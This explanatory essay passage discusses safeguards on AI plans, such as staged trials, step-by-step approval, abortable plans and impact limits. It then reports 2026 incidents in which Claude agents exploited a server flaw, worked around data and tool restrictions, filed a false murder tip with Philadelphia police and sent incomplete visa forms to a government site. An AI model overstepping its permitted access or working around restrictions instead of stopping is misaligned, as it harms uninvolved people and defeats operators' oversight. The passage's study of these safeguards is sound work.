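Operators can slow such a plan down by trying it on a small part of the system first, as drug companies do with patients. Suppose an AI proposes a new system for screening a bank's payments, and the system will wrongly freeze the account of one customer in 5,000. Among a million customers, it would freeze about 200 accounts. If the bank tries it on 10,000 first, it will freeze about two. But there is a 14 per cent chance that it freezes none, and if two customers do complain, the bank might not connect their complaints with the new system. A smaller trial does less damage, but operators also learn less from it.

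A small trial can miss effects that appear only at full scale. If an AI painted every car in a city pink, the police could no longer identify a stolen car by its colour, but a trial on ten cars would not reveal this problem. A short trial would also miss effects that take years to appear.

Approving a plan one step at a time resembles the pauses in sentinel dosing. If one step has a surprising result, the operators can refuse the next. This helps only if they wait long enough to see the result, and it would not reveal a harm caused by several harmless-looking steps together. To keep operators attentive, it makes sense to concentrate approvals on steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, paying a stranger or publishing a document.

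Arbital also suggests "conservative planning", in which the AI prefers plans similar to ones people have already approved. If asked for a burrito, it would cook one instead of inventing a machine to assemble it from molecules. People know more about the side effects of familiar methods, so this should reduce surprises. It would be less useful when a familiar method is used in an unfamiliar place. Engineers had built many reservoirs before the one at Southern Indian Lake, but few on frozen ground.

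### Stopping halfway and limiting the impact

Switching off an AI does not necessarily stop what it has started. If it has built tiny machines to paint cars, they may keep running unless they are stopped too. Arbital calls a plan "abortable" if, at any moment, the AI could fairly quickly turn it into a plan with a low impact. Releasing insects to control weeds is not abortable in this sense, because the insects keep breeding even if the scientists who released them change their minds. Prescribing a daily drug is closer to abortable, because patients can stop taking it.

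Many useful plans have a stage when stopping is more dangerous than continuing. Before each flight, airline pilots work out a speed above which they will normally take off even if an engine fails, because too little runway would be left to stop. Operators could ask an AI to mark any such points in its plan and wait for separate approval before passing them.

An abort button would be most useful for visible harms, such as a painting machine that starts damaging houses. It would not help with mercury in fish that nobody had tested, because nobody would know to press it.

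A limit on impact can reduce harm that nobody has noticed. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI that has to fill a cauldron builds a robot that copies itself and floods inhabited areas. If the AI avoided needlessly large changes, it would choose a more modest method, even if nobody had told it that floods are bad. Similarly, permits that cap a factory's total emissions limit the damage from effects that scientists have not yet discovered.

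Defining the limit is still difficult. According to Arbital, an AI might keep changes small by freezing everything around it, or by altering people's brains so that they do not notice their cars are pink. Tests in simple settings have been more encouraging. In 2020, Alexander Turner and colleagues trained AI agents in a grid-based game with a penalty for changing their ability to achieve a randomly generated goal. The agents still completed their tasks and avoided many side effects. But the game was much simpler than real environments such as groundwater, and a limit on each plan would not stop the effects of many small plans from adding up, as leaks from thousands of petrol tanks did. A strict limit would also rule out some worthwhile large plans.

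### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

Some recent accidents with AI agents show how these safeguards work in practice. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data or on their own tools, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than break-ins it had disclosed earlier.

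On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after it was submitted, and the police had not known about it. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the police criticised the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip, and that officials met Anthropic's representatives.

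The tip met all four conditions unusually well. It appeared at once and left a record, someone could trace it to a particular model, and the police could discard it. Still, nobody reported it for almost twelve weeks. The website's handling of spam, which was unrelated to Anthropic's safeguards, kept the tip from wasting detectives' time.

Finding such an action among an AI company's records is a large job. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for the earlier break-ins. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and these revealed a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found no other case as serious.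 These records are more detailed than those kept for dams, but a search can still miss what its designers did not think to look for, and Claude may share some blind spots with the models it is checking.

A person asked to approve the murder tip would almost certainly have refused. But approval steps and impact limits work only if the AI respects them. Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice websites failed to load. If those dates are right, the same failure happened again about three months later.

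Cross also reports that a White House task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour immediately. Drug companies in the United States already have a similar duty to report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning about it. Such deadlines speed up reporting but do not help if the company has not noticed the problem.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and that it also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Like withdrawing a drug, cutting off access works without anyone having to predict the next harmful action. But it does not cover agents that customers use on the open web, and Anthropic also has a harder time learning in advance how its models will behave there.
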